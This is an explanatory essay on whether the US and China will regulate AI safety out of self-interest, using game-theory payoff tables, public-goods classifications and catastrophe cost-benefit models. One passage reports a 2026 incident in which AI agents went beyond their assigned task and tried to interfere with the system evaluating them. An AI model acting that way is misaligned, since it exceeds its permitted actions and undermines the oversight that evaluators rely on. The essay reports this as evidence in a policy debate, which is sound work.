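# Will Governments Regulate AI Safely Out of National Self-Interest? The Game Theory and the Record

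## What does it mean to say that countries will regulate AI in their own interest?

AI safety regulation is the set of rules a government uses to try to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. The harm might come from an accident, misuse, or a loss of control, where an AI system acts against human wishes and people cannot stop or correct it. Most of the companies that build the most capable systems are American or Chinese, and no higher authority can set rules for both countries. Researchers disagree about whether each government will make AI safe for its own reasons or whether safety requires a treaty.

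Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives a full statement of the first view in his essay *The Hopium Wars* (2024). In the United States, drugs and aircraft must meet safety standards before they can be sold. China and nearly every other country have such standards too, and Tegmark writes that they adopted them "out of national self-interest, not as a favor to other nations." He thinks it logical for countries to treat AI the same way. Each would allow AI tools that people can control, but hold back AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks) until its makers could give quantitative guarantees of its safety. Regulators in different countries would compare notes later, as drug regulators did.

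Supporters of a treaty doubt that domestic regulation would be enough. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, gives three reasons why researchers prefer agreements to domestic rules: checking compliance takes cooperation, because the supply chain for AI hardware is global; the harms cross borders; and competition could lead states to neglect safety. CeSIA's *International Governance*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, asks whether countries can simply regulate AI at home and answers "no, not effectively." Some go further and hold that a country has to race, whatever its rival does. Racing here means developing AI faster by doing less safety work, to get ahead of a rival or avoid falling behind.

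### What counts as the national interest

The national interest is what makes a country as a whole safer or better off, judged separately from what its government chooses. If we inferred the interest from the government's choices instead, a strict AI law would be in the country's interest when it passed, and so would its repeal a year later. Countries would then always regulate AI in their own interest by definition, and no evidence could show otherwise. Evidence can count against the claim only if people can say what would make the country safer or better off before they look at what its government chose.

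People can still disagree about what a country's self-interest includes. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) take it to be mainly the country's survival, prosperity and position among other states. A crash programme to build AGI might improve a country's position but worsen its chances of survival. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) follow defensive realism, a school of international relations which holds that states act above all to survive, and they add that no state would survive human extinction. Someone who gave more weight to position could agree with them on every fact about the technology and still favour racing.

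### Four premises

The idea that self-interest will make AI safe depends on four premises, any one of which can be false while the others are true.

The claim that countries will regulate AI in their own interest assumes, first, that unsafe AI harms the country that builds it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, a 2025 law article, defends this premise on the grounds that AI technology spreads quickly, so a country that drops its rules to race ends up handing dangerous capabilities to its adversaries. The likely damage must also exceed everything the country gains by skipping the precaution, including any advantage over a rival. Every country with motor traffic, for example, accepts road deaths because it values the traffic more.

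The government then has to recognise the danger and act on it, which are separate steps. For example, in November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong (jacquesthibs, 2026), points out that the text does not call for slowing down.

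A government can recognize a danger and still choose not to regulate it. Roussel and colleagues describe "nested games," in which an American administration competes in the next presidential election while also competing with China, and a move that helps it in the election may hurt the country against China. Companies can also influence the choice. *AI regulation* models companies that capture regulators by sharing with a jurisdiction some of the profit they make from its lax rules. Chatham House, the London foreign policy institute, observes that the United States can regulate its AI industry at home whenever it chooses, and that it currently prefers to shield the industry from any regulation. Defining the national interest independently of what a government does allows people to ask whether that preference serves the country or only its companies.

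The last premise is that separate national actions add up to safety for the world. If ten countries can build a dangerous system and nine forbid it, the tenth can still build it. Tegmark allows for this in the final step of his plan, where the United States and China have each adopted standards at home and are "jointly strong-arming the rest of the world to follow suit," so that companies cannot escape to countries with weak governments. The two powers would have their own reasons for doing this, but it is still joint coercion, and his argument depends on it because domestic rules do not reach every place where someone could build AGI.

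The remedy depends on which premise fails. Better evidence about AI might fix the second, while the third may need a change in domestic politics. Neither would fix the fourth if the problem is another country's choices.

### Acting alone, acting in step, and what the rules cover

A country can regulate AI in its own interest without acting alone. Unilateral restraint means holding back from a technology without any promise that others will do the same, as when a country bans an unsafe drug. Reciprocal restraint means holding back on the understanding, written or not, that a rival will respond in kind. A binding agreement commits the parties formally, usually with some way of checking compliance and some penalty for a breach. Such agreements are binding only to a degree because, as the political scientist Kenneth Oye (1985) put it in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, states cannot hand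 ultimate control of their conduct to a higher authority, and so they cannot guarantee that they will keep their promises.

National self-interest can be a reason for countries to agree to enforceable limits on AI. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that neither Washington nor Beijing gains from losing control of AI, but that restraint is rational for each only if it is confident enough that the other is also constrained. After a summit in September 2026, the two governments set up a channel for dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). The channel does not commit either government to restraint.

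A second distinction is between rules on use and limits on development. Rules on use govern what people may do with an AI system, such as selling it to the public or letting it run a power grid. Limits on development govern whether, and how fast, anyone may build more capable systems. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for a limit on development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he argued for slower improvement in the capabilities of AI models.

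Tegmark wants to regulate both the use and the development of AGI. He would pause its deployment, as regulators block sales of an unapproved drug, and restrict the development of AGI that might prove uncontrollable, as governments restrict bioengineering work that could start a pandemic. His best-known precedents, though, are mostly rules on use. A country that stops developing stronger AI might give a rival a military advantage, a risk it doesn't run by keeping an unsafe drug off its shelves. The long record of drug and aircraft standards is good evidence that governments will regulate products for their own citizens' sake, but much weaker evidence that they will slow down in a contest with a rival.

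Rules on use may also come too late. Wagman cites a 2026 incident in which AI agents from OpenAI went beyond their assigned task and tried to interfere with the system that was evaluating them. This happened during a test, so a rule about products on sale would not have applied. Hunter Ash, a commentator whom *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) quotes in order to rebut, makes a more general point. A country can build nuclear weapons and never fire them, but in the view of those who fear AGI, "Making it and 'firing' it are the same action." If so, only a limit on development would help, and that form of restraint disadvantages a country most if its rival carries on.

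### One table, five games

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what someone else chooses. The simplest version has two players with two options each. Here, a country and its rival each decide whether to hold back or to race, without knowing what the other has decided. Game theorists call holding back "cooperating" and racing "defecting", even when the two have no agreement. The country then faces four possible results, each with a standard letter.

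| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | R (both cooperate) | S (cooperate alone) |
| Country races | T (defect alone) | P (both defect) |

R stands for reward, S for sucker's payoff, T for temptation and P for punishment. A best response is the choice that serves a player best given the other player's choice. We find the country's best responses by reading down the columns, comparing R with T if the rival holds back and S with P if the rival races. A choice that wins both comparisons is a dominant strategy, meaning it is the best response whatever the rival does. An equilibrium, short for Nash equilibrium, is a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone, though the result may be bad for both.

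The outcome now depends on the order of the four payoffs. In the tables below, 4 is a player's best result and 1 its worst, and the country's number comes first in each cell.

In the harmony game the order is R > T > S > P.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 4, 4 | 2, 3 |
| Country races | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |

A country does better by holding back whether its rival holds back (4 against 3) or not (2 against 1), so it will hold back on its own. This would still be true if S and T switched places. Oye's example is free trade as seen by a pure economic liberal, who thinks openness is best for a country whether or not others open their markets. In this game, unilateral restraint is easy and a treaty adds little.

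Exchange the two lowest payoffs and the result is the stag hunt, with R > T > P > S.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Country races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The stag hunt is named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, while any one of them can leave and catch a rabbit. Each country's best response is to do whatever the other does. There are two equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both race, and both countries prefer the first. A country's choice therefore depends on how confident it is that its rival will hold back. Suppose the payoffs are amounts rather than just rankings: 4 if both hold back, 3 for racing alone, 2 if both race, and 1 for holding back alone. If q is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 4q + 1(1 − q), or 1 + 3q, on average,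 and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q. Holding back is better when q is above one half. If being left behind is a catastrophe worth −5 instead of 1, q must be above seven eighths. Two countries that both want restraint may still race because neither is confident enough that the other will hold back.

The prisoner's dilemma has the order T > R > P > S.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
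| Country holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Country races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Racing is the dominant strategy here because it gives a country 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival races. Both countries therefore race and get 2 each, though both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. Reassurance would solve a stag hunt, but it doesn't help in a single round of this game, because a country that is certain its rival will hold back gets its highest payoff by racing. A country acting alone will hold back only if something changes the payoffs, such as a penalty for racing or the prospect of facing the same rival again.

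Chicken takes its name from two drivers who speed towards each other to see who swerves. W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* notes that its payoffs have the same order as in the prisoner's dilemma, except that the last two are reversed (T > R > S > P).

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Country races | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

In Chicken, neither racing nor holding back is a dominant strategy, and each country's best response is to do the opposite of what its rival does. A country that is sure its rival will race does best to hold back, because the worst result is for both to race. Each would prefer to be the one that races, so each has a reason to look reckless. This complicates the fourth premise, because although Chicken has equilibria in which one country restrains itself purely out of self-interest, the other country races in all of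 them.

Deadlock has the order T > P > R > S.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| Country races | 4, 1 | 3, 3 |

Both countries race, and both prefer this outcome to mutual restraint, so diplomats have no shared gain to secure. Oye gives the example of a Soviet Union and a United States that each prefer an arms race to arms control.

Bruns (2018) shows how small changes in the ranking of outcomes turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt and then into a game without conflict. For AI, each change corresponds to a belief about the world. R rises above T if building the technology first is so dangerous to the builder that a mutual halt is better than victory. S rises above P if joining a race the rival has already entered makes matters worse even for the country that joins. P rises above R if a country wants the benefits of competition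 more than it fears the risks.

The payoffs in the table also depend on whose they are, so a country's true payoffs could form a harmony game while its government acts on payoffs that form a prisoner's dilemma. The first premise concerns the country's true payoffs. As Roussel and colleagues stress, leaders choose by the payoffs they believe in, and the second premise fails if these differ from the true ones. The third may fail if the leaders' own rewards differ from the country's.

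### The disagreement over which game it is

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal argument for a duty on states to regulate AI, says that "we are in a prisoner's dilemma." Katzke and Futerman disagree, arguing that a race to superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually all economically relevant fields) is a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. Tegmark describes a "suicide race" in which both sides lose massively if either finishes, which is close to harmony. President Trump told reporters in September 2026, "Whoever wins with AI wins," which better fits a prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock. One game may also not describe all of AI. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios built on classic games, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas, brinkmanship as chicken and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt.

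Many public statements by officials and experts fit more than one of these games. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both sides have an interest in avoiding a catastrophe and that both have said AI is valuable for global competition. A shared wish to avoid catastrophe suggests that R is above P. It doesn't show whether T is above R, the comparison that distinguishes the prisoner's dilemma from the stag hunt.

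Watching the two countries race doesn't show which game they are in either, because mutual racing is an equilibrium in the stag hunt, the prisoner's dilemma and deadlock. Oye passes on a warning from a fellow political scientist, Harrison Wagner, that anyone who sees conflict should first consider whether there is any common interest at all, and anyone who sees cooperation should consider whether anybody was tempted to cheat. Telling the games apart requires evidence about the payoffs, including how likely a loss of control is, how much the winner of a race would gain, and how badly the loser would fare. People who expect countries to make AI safe for their own sake and people who expect them to race agree on most of the logic, and disagree largely about which of these games the countries are in.

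## Which AI risks does a country have reason to regulate alone?

A government that considers only its own people will adopt a safety rule if the rule prevents more harm at home than it costs there. Let H be the harm the rule prevents worldwide, h the share of that harm that would have fallen at home, and C the cost at home. The government adopts the rule when h × H > C. It ignores the harm that would have fallen on people abroad, which economists call an externality.

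Suppose a rule would cost a country 10 and prevent harm worth 30 worldwide. The country gains by adopting the rule alone only if more than a third of that harm would have fallen at home. If the share is a quarter, the country would pay 10 to save 7.5, so it declines, even though the world would be better off by 20. If the share is half, it saves 15 and adopts the rule. Four countries that each suffer a quarter of the harm could split the cost, each paying 2.5 to save 7.5, but they would need an agreement because each would do best if the other three paid.

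The cost of regulating, C, also differs between countries. A country that imports its AI gives up few profits or jobs when it restricts a product, while the United States and China give up more. Sometimes a rule benefits the companies it binds. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a regulator, a company that builds a general-purpose AI system, and specialists who adapt the system for particular uses. In the model, weak standards that bind only the specialists can reduce safety. Stronger standards that bind the company as well can leave it and the specialists better off than no regulation would, because the rule commits each to safety. The model includes no rival country, so its evidence that C can be small or negative applies only where foreign competition doesn't matter.

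### When the harm is a catastrophe

The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so it would bear a small share of the losses from a worldwide catastrophe. But those losses would be so large that the American share alone could justify a great expense. A safety rule only lowers the probability of a catastrophe, so a country has reason to adopt one alone when p × L > C, where p is the reduction in probability from the country's own rule, L is the country's own loss if the catastrophe happens, and C is the cost of the rule. If L is 10,000, a rule that costs 10 is worth adopting when it lowers the probability by more than a tenth of a percentage point. If p is zero, the rule is not worth adopting however large L is.

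Shulman and Thornley make this calculation for the United States, using the government's own methods, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people out of fewer than 9 billion, which gives each American at least a five-in-nine chance of dying in it. Lowering the probability of such an event over a decade by 0.1 percentage points therefore saves at least 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting by 7% a year for ten years. Shulman and Thornley estimate that a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters would cost less than $400 billion, so its benefits to Americans alone would exceed its cost.

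On these figures, the package breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.06 points. The 0.1-point reduction is a judgement, and Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points more likely. Only about $10 billion of the cost is for AI, and it would pay for research on safety and governance. Limiting AI development would cost far more, because the country would also lose some of the technology's benefits. The calculation is therefore a better argument for spending on safety than for limits on development. Self-interest would not justify the United States paying $1 trillion alone for the same 0.1-point reduction, but the measure would be worthwhile for a group of countries that split the cost.

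The economist Charles Jones reaches a similar result by a different route. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, derives the share of national income, s, that people should spend on reducing the risk if they care only about themselves:

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption, about 180 for an average American. With a risk of 1% and a cautious effectiveness of 0.01, the formula gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, or spending of about 1.8% of national income. His fuller model, in which spending can remove at most half of a 1% risk, implies spending 15.8%. The exceptions are mostly cases where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

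Effectiveness multiplies everything else in the formula, so if spending would achieve nothing, the right amount to spend is zero. Jones models a whole population acting as one, but a country controls only its own efforts, and what those achieve depends on how they combine with everyone else's.

### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

A public good is a benefit that nobody can be shut out of and does not shrink as more people enjoy it. A lower risk of worldwide catastrophe is a public good shared by countries. Economists had traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that it can also depend on the smallest or largest contribution. Barrett (2007), in *Why cooperate?*, sorts global problems in the same way.

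Suppose three countries put 2, 5 and 9 units of effort into safety, and the middle one raises its effort from 5 to 8.

| Type of good | What determines safety | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | The sum of all efforts | 16 | 19 |
| Weakest link | The smallest effort | 2 | 2 |
| Best shot | The largest effort | 9 | 9 |

The country's extra work makes the world safer only in the first case. Even then, the country will do too little, because it bears the whole burden of any extra work but gets only part of the benefit. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions is the usual example.

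A best-shot good needs only one supplier. According to Barrett's chapter in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), someone will probably supply the good if the country that gains most from it gains more than the whole cost. The polio vaccines met this condition. An American charity paid for the research with American children in mind, and doctors around the world now use the results. But if two countries could each afford to pay, each may wait for the other, as in Chicken. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989), Harrison and Hirshleifer had people contribute in turn under each of the three rules and found, as theory predicts, the most free riding with best-shot goods and the least with weakest-link goods.

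A country has little reason to free ride on a weakest-link good, because doing less lowers its own safety along with everyone else's. But as in the stag hunt, its effort is wasted if another country does less. Smallpox could come back from any country where it survived, so every country had to eliminate it. Barrett reports that eradication cost about $100 million more than controlling the disease would have, and saves the world about $1.35 billion a year. Each country had enough reason to do its part once the others had done theirs, but some poor countries lacked the means, and the campaign nearly failed.

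### Where five AI risks belong

Countries have the clearest reason to regulate unsafe products alone. A faulty medical AI system mostly harms patients in the countries that allow it, so a country that bans it gets most of the benefit whatever other countries do. Governments have often regulated dangers like this at home before agreeing on international rules. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which led first to safety improvements in the United States and later contributed to international standards.

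Fraud is also mostly a domestic matter when the company, the fraudster and the victim are in one country. It is harder to control when a fraudster abroad uses a model that anyone can download. Training an advanced model takes far more computing power than running one, so many more people can misuse a model than could have built it. A government can still protect its own people without another country's help, for example by making banks check suspicious payments.

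Cyberattack tools pose more than one type of problem. A country that makes its hospitals and power companies repair their software gets much of the benefit itself. Keeping a dangerous tool out of circulation is closer to a weakest-link problem, since one careless release can arm attackers everywhere. Developing a repair for widely used software is a best-shot problem, because everyone can install the repair once someone has made it.

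Barrett classes defence against a biological attack as a weakest-link good, because a pathogen released in one country threatens all of them. He expects countries to spend too little on preventing an attack and more on limiting the damage at home, such as by stockpiling vaccines. The same reasoning applies to AI systems that could help someone engineer a pathogen, and many countries are weak links. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) quotes a biosecurity organisation as saying that 94% of countries have no national oversight of research that could be put to harmful use. A country can still benefit from acting alone. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. On that figure, cutting the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year to Americans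 alone.

Loss of control is the risk whose classification is most disputed. Blomquist and colleagues apply all three types of public good to AI safety. Safety is a weakest-link good because unsafe development anywhere could endanger everyone. A technical breakthrough, such as a way to prove that a system will behave as intended, would be a best-shot good, and one rich country could pay for it. Shared standards for assessing safety would be a total-effort good because they would need broad participation.

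The best-shot view is the most hopeful for a country acting alone, but *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that safety research would not be enough even if it succeeded. A controllable AI system would still give an advantage to whoever built it first, and developers might skip safety checks when a competitor was close to a breakthrough. One country can discover a safety method, but every developer of dangerous systems has to use it. A country may also be reluctant to share the method because, as Blomquist and colleagues note, research that makes AI safer often makes it more capable.

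The weakest-link view can be too pessimistic, because one country's restraint can lower the total risk even if others keep building. Suppose two countries are building dangerous systems and each has an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. If one country stops, the total falls to 10%, a cut of 9 points. With ten such countries, the total is about 65%, and one country stopping cuts it by only about 4 points. If another country were certain to cause the catastrophe anyway, stopping would not lower the risk at all. The value of acting alone depends on how many others can build the system and how likely they are to lose control of it. These figures assume that when one country stops, the others do not speed up or take in the developers who leave.

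### Do strict rules drive companies away or spread abroad?

In a race to the bottom, companies and investment move to countries with lax rules, and governments weaken their own rules to keep them. When companies leave, a rule prevents less harm and costs the country more. The rule in the earlier example costs 10 and prevents harm of 30, half of it at home. If a third of the dangerous activity moves abroad and does the same harm from there, the rule prevents only 20, of which 10 is at home. The country then breaks even, and any loss of jobs or investment makes the rule a net loss.

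The case for this effect in AI rests more on reasoning than on measurement. In Barrett's account of pollution, a country that cuts its emissions raises its industry's costs, so production shifts elsewhere and emissions rise there. Blomquist and colleagues warn of "regulatory flight" by AI developers but do not measure it. *The Tragedy of Productivity* also predicts that companies will exploit differences between national rules. It cites a 2016 model in which competing teams skimp on safety, but acknowledges that the model doesn't include jurisdictions.

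European AI companies trail American and Chinese ones, but Emery-Xu and colleagues say it would be wrong to blame Europe's approach to regulation. They do think strict standards could make catching up harder, and they report that the French company Mistral used this argument when it lobbied for looser rules on general-purpose AI. A government may therefore weaken a rule because it fears that companies will fall behind or leave, whether or not they would.

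Strict rules can also spread, because a company has reason to follow the strictest large market's rules worldwide when it cannot afford to leave that market and one version of its product costs less than two. In the 1990s the political scientist David Vogel described a "California effect", named after the state's strict standards for car emissions, which carmakers had to meet because the market was too large to abandon. The legal scholar Anu Bradford later named the European Union's similar influence on companies and governments elsewhere the "Brussels effect".

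Privacy law is a good test of whether strict rules spread beyond the place that made them, because scholars have often cited it as a leading example. In *The Missing "California Effect" in Data Privacy Law*, Jens Frankenreiter tracked the privacy policies of almost 700 webpages for two years from November 2017, a period in which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) came into force. If a single policy for all users were cheaper, American services would have given Americans the new European protections. Most instead gave Europeans more protection than Americans. Google and Facebook introduced new policies worldwide, but in an article for ProMarket Frankenreiter calls them "outliers, not the norm." The study covers what companies promised in their policies, which may differ from what they did with people's data.

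Governments also copy strict laws. Switzerland aligned its privacy law with the GDPR in 2023. *Automated Boilerplate* (2025), a study of Swiss privacy policies, notes that such copying is common but that there is little evidence about what the copied laws achieve.

How far a strict AI rule spreads to other countries may depend largely on what it covers. A company can filter a chatbot's answers differently in Paris and Chicago at little cost, just as a website can show different privacy policies. Training a separate model for each market would cost far more, so a strict rule on training might spread further, unless the company withheld the model from the strict market.

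A country can also use access to its market as leverage. The United States bars airlines that do not meet its safety standards from flying into the country, which gives foreign airlines a reason to comply. Emery-Xu and colleagues think similar conditions could reduce the race to the bottom in civilian AI, but do not expect them to work for military AI, which a government can develop without selling anything abroad.

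### When national standards are enough

Emery-Xu and colleagues classify ways of governing a powerful technology by who enforces the rules and which stage they apply to: development, proliferation (spread to others) or deployment (use).

| | Professions and companies | National governments | International bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Researchers' own limits on their work | Caps on the technology, enforced by each state | Inspections by an international agency |
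| Proliferation | Norms about what to publish | Non-proliferation agreements and export controls | An international monopoly |
| Deployment | Voluntary standards | National standards | International regulation |

They conclude that national standards, such as the EU's AI Act, are promising for deployment but less so for development and proliferation. They reason, as in the home-harm calculation, that when a rule protects people from how others use AI, a country loses little if its neighbours choose differently. If France protects its citizens' privacy and America does not, they write, "so much the worse for America." *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a catastrophe, also holds that countries do not need identical rules, though they do need to watch for gaps where development or use crosses borders.

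That tolerance becomes dangerous when a country can gain power by developing AI faster than its rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare restricting one's own country, with no wider framework, to "hoping unilateral disarmament will lead to world peace." They still see a place for national standards at this stage, because a government can use them to control its companies. Controlling its own military is harder because defence programmes are secret and governments sometimes exempt themselves, as when they ban research on biological and chemical weapons but allow it for developing countermeasures. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect national standards to work better when the countries developing the technology are on good terms, because each then has less reason to break its own rules in the name of national security.

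## When is racing the better choice whatever the rival does?

Racing is a country's best choice whatever its rival does if the country does better by racing than by holding back, both when the rival holds back (T > R) and when the rival races (P > S). Both conditions hold in the prisoner's dilemma and in deadlock.

### The argument for racing

Most public arguments against slowing down concern what happens if China carries on. When an open letter in 2023 called for a six-month halt to AI research and deployment, the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, objected in *Stop the AI Pause* (2023) that a halt by the United States alone would erode its advantages over China. In September 2026, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) made a similar argument against a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence,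 saying a ban would "hand China a strategic advantage without eliminating the underlying risks" (ITIF, 2026). Some critics of the race accept this point. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) disputes much of what Amodei has written about the danger of a Chinese lead but agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues.

These are all reasons to think P is above S, which is also true in a stag hunt. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know that AGI is unsafe but are more afraid of the other getting it first. If fear were the only motive, each would stop once it was certain the other had stopped.

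In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, makes the stronger claim that a country would be tempted to race even then. He expects superintelligence to give a decisive economic and military advantage, and thinks the survival of the free world will be at stake. He considers a safety treaty fanciful because any government that feared superintelligence would also see that falling a few months behind could mean staying behind for good. Either side could break out of an agreement by racing ahead, and each would know that the other could. He therefore expects any arms control arrangement to be extremely unstable, at least in the early period around superintelligence. In the terms of the table, he thinks T is above R.

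Whether he is right affects what a deal would need to contain. In September 2026 the foreign policy scholar Hal Brands wrote in AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* that if the United States is thinking about slowing down, it needs to get serious about ensuring that China does too. In a stag hunt, good evidence of Chinese restraint would be enough, but in a one-round prisoner's dilemma someone would also have to enforce the deal.

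### From two prisoners to the security dilemma

The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950 at RAND, an American research organisation, and Albert Tucker, another mathematician, later named it. In the usual story, the police question two suspects separately. Each suspect gets a shorter sentence by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both get shorter sentences if they both stay silent than if they betray each other.

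In the same year, the political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma." A state that arms itself to feel safer makes its neighbours less safe, they arm in response, and everyone ends up less secure. In 1971 Glenn Snyder compared the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken as models of international politics. In 1978 Robert Jervis analysed the security dilemma. According to *The Tragedy of Productivity*, he treated it as a prisoner's dilemma when a state does better by arming whatever others do, and as a stag hunt when a state prefers restraint as long as it expects restraint from others. He argued that even states that all want peace may arm, because no authority can hold them to their promises.

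The problem is worse when nobody can tell offensive from defensive capabilities, as Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) point out in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. This is often true of AI. A model that finds flaws in software can help a country repair its own systems or break into a rival's.

### A model with two equal countries

Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who work at RAND, set out to find when a race to AGI between two equal countries is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country chooses once, without knowing what the other has chosen, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. The baseline pace corresponds to holding back, but a country that chooses it is still trying to build AGI. Exactly one of the two countries succeeds. Four quantities determine the payoffs:

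- A is what the country that develops AGI first receives.
- B is what the other country receives, mainly from adopting the technology later.
- x is the probability that a country holding back beats a rival that races. It is less than one half.
- c is the cost to each country if either of them races. It covers misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

If both countries make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.3. A country that races alone wins 70% of the time, so on average it gets 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6, minus the cost c. The same reasoning gives the other three payoffs.

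| Outcome for the country | Formula | If c = 1 | If c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (races alone) | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| R (both hold back) | 0.5A + 0.5B | 6 | 6 |
| P (both race) | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 5 | 3 |
| S (holds back alone) | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 3.4 | 1.4 |

Subtracting R from T leaves (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c, so a country facing a cautious rival does better by racing when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

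Racing raises the country's chance of winning by 0.5 − x, and the winner's advantage is A − B. The average gain from racing is the product of the two, here 0.2 × 8 = 1.6.

The other two comparisons always come out the same way. P is above S by 1.6 whatever the value of c, because both countries lose c in either case, and R is above P by exactly c. The type of game therefore depends on whether the gain from racing exceeds c. When c is 1, the gain is larger and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c rises to 3, it exceeds the gain and the game becomes a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are then both equilibria.

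### Can holding back alone ever pay?

The payoffs also determine how confident a country must be that its rival will hold back for holding back to be the better choice. Let q be the probability the country assigns to its rival holding back. If the country holds back, it gives up the 1.6 it would gain from racing, and it avoids the loss c only if the rival holds back too, so it avoids an average loss of q × c. Holding back is better when q × c is more than 1.6. That requires q to be above about 53% if c is 3, but only above 10% if c is 16.

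If the country is certain that its rival will race, q is zero, and racing is the better choice in this model however large c is. If c were 1,000, for example, the country would get −995.6 by holding back and −994 by racing, so it would still gain 1.6 by racing.

This result depends on the assumption that both countries bear c in full as soon as either of them races. ITIF assumes something similar when it warns that an American ban would leave the risks in place. The assumption is questionable even within the model, because Abraham and colleagues describe a careful country's AGI as less risky but still include c in full in the payoffs when that country wins.

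Suppose instead that the two countries lose c only if a racing country wins. A country that holds back alone still has a 30% chance of winning and so of preventing the disaster. It gets 4.4 − 0.7c, while joining the race gives it 6 − c. Holding back alone is better when 0.3c is more than 1.6, which means c is above about 5.3. When c is 10, for example, holding back gives −2.6 and racing gives −4. The game is harmony when c is above about 5.3, a stag hunt when c is between about 2.3 and 5.3, and a prisoner's dilemma when c is below that range.

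A country that stopped work altogether could not use this argument, because it would have no chance of winning. To justify staying out, it would need to believe that two racing countries are more dangerous than one, a possibility Abraham and colleagues list among the limits of their model. If it acts alone, its choice depends on how much danger its own entry would add. Before counting any harm, it gets 2 by staying out and an average of 6 by racing, so joining is worth 4. If the harm is 3 when one country races and 8 when two do, joining adds 5, more than the 4 it gains, so it should stay out.

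### How much is winning worth?

Much of the disagreement between supporters and critics of racing is about A − B. One extreme is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* quotes his definition, an advantage sufficient to achieve "complete world domination," and notes that supporters of racing usually use milder terms, such as Amodei's "robust military superiority."

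Abraham and colleagues assume that B is positive, since the losing country can still adopt AGI. Someone who agrees with Aschenbrenner that survival is at stake would put B far below zero. If B is −40 instead of 2, the winner's advantage is 50 and the gain from racing is 10. A cost of 3 was enough to make the earlier game a stag hunt, but with these payoffs the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

The gain from racing is smaller when the rival can catch up quickly. If B is 6, it falls to 0.8, and even a cost of 1 produces a stag hunt. The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* expects competitors to replicate AGI, and notes that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. It puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14, even though the United States tightened its controls on chip exports over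 the same period. Chinese companies also build on models developed in the United States and make them more efficient, which the *Washington Examiner*'s *The US-China AI war heats up* calls a "second-mover advantage."

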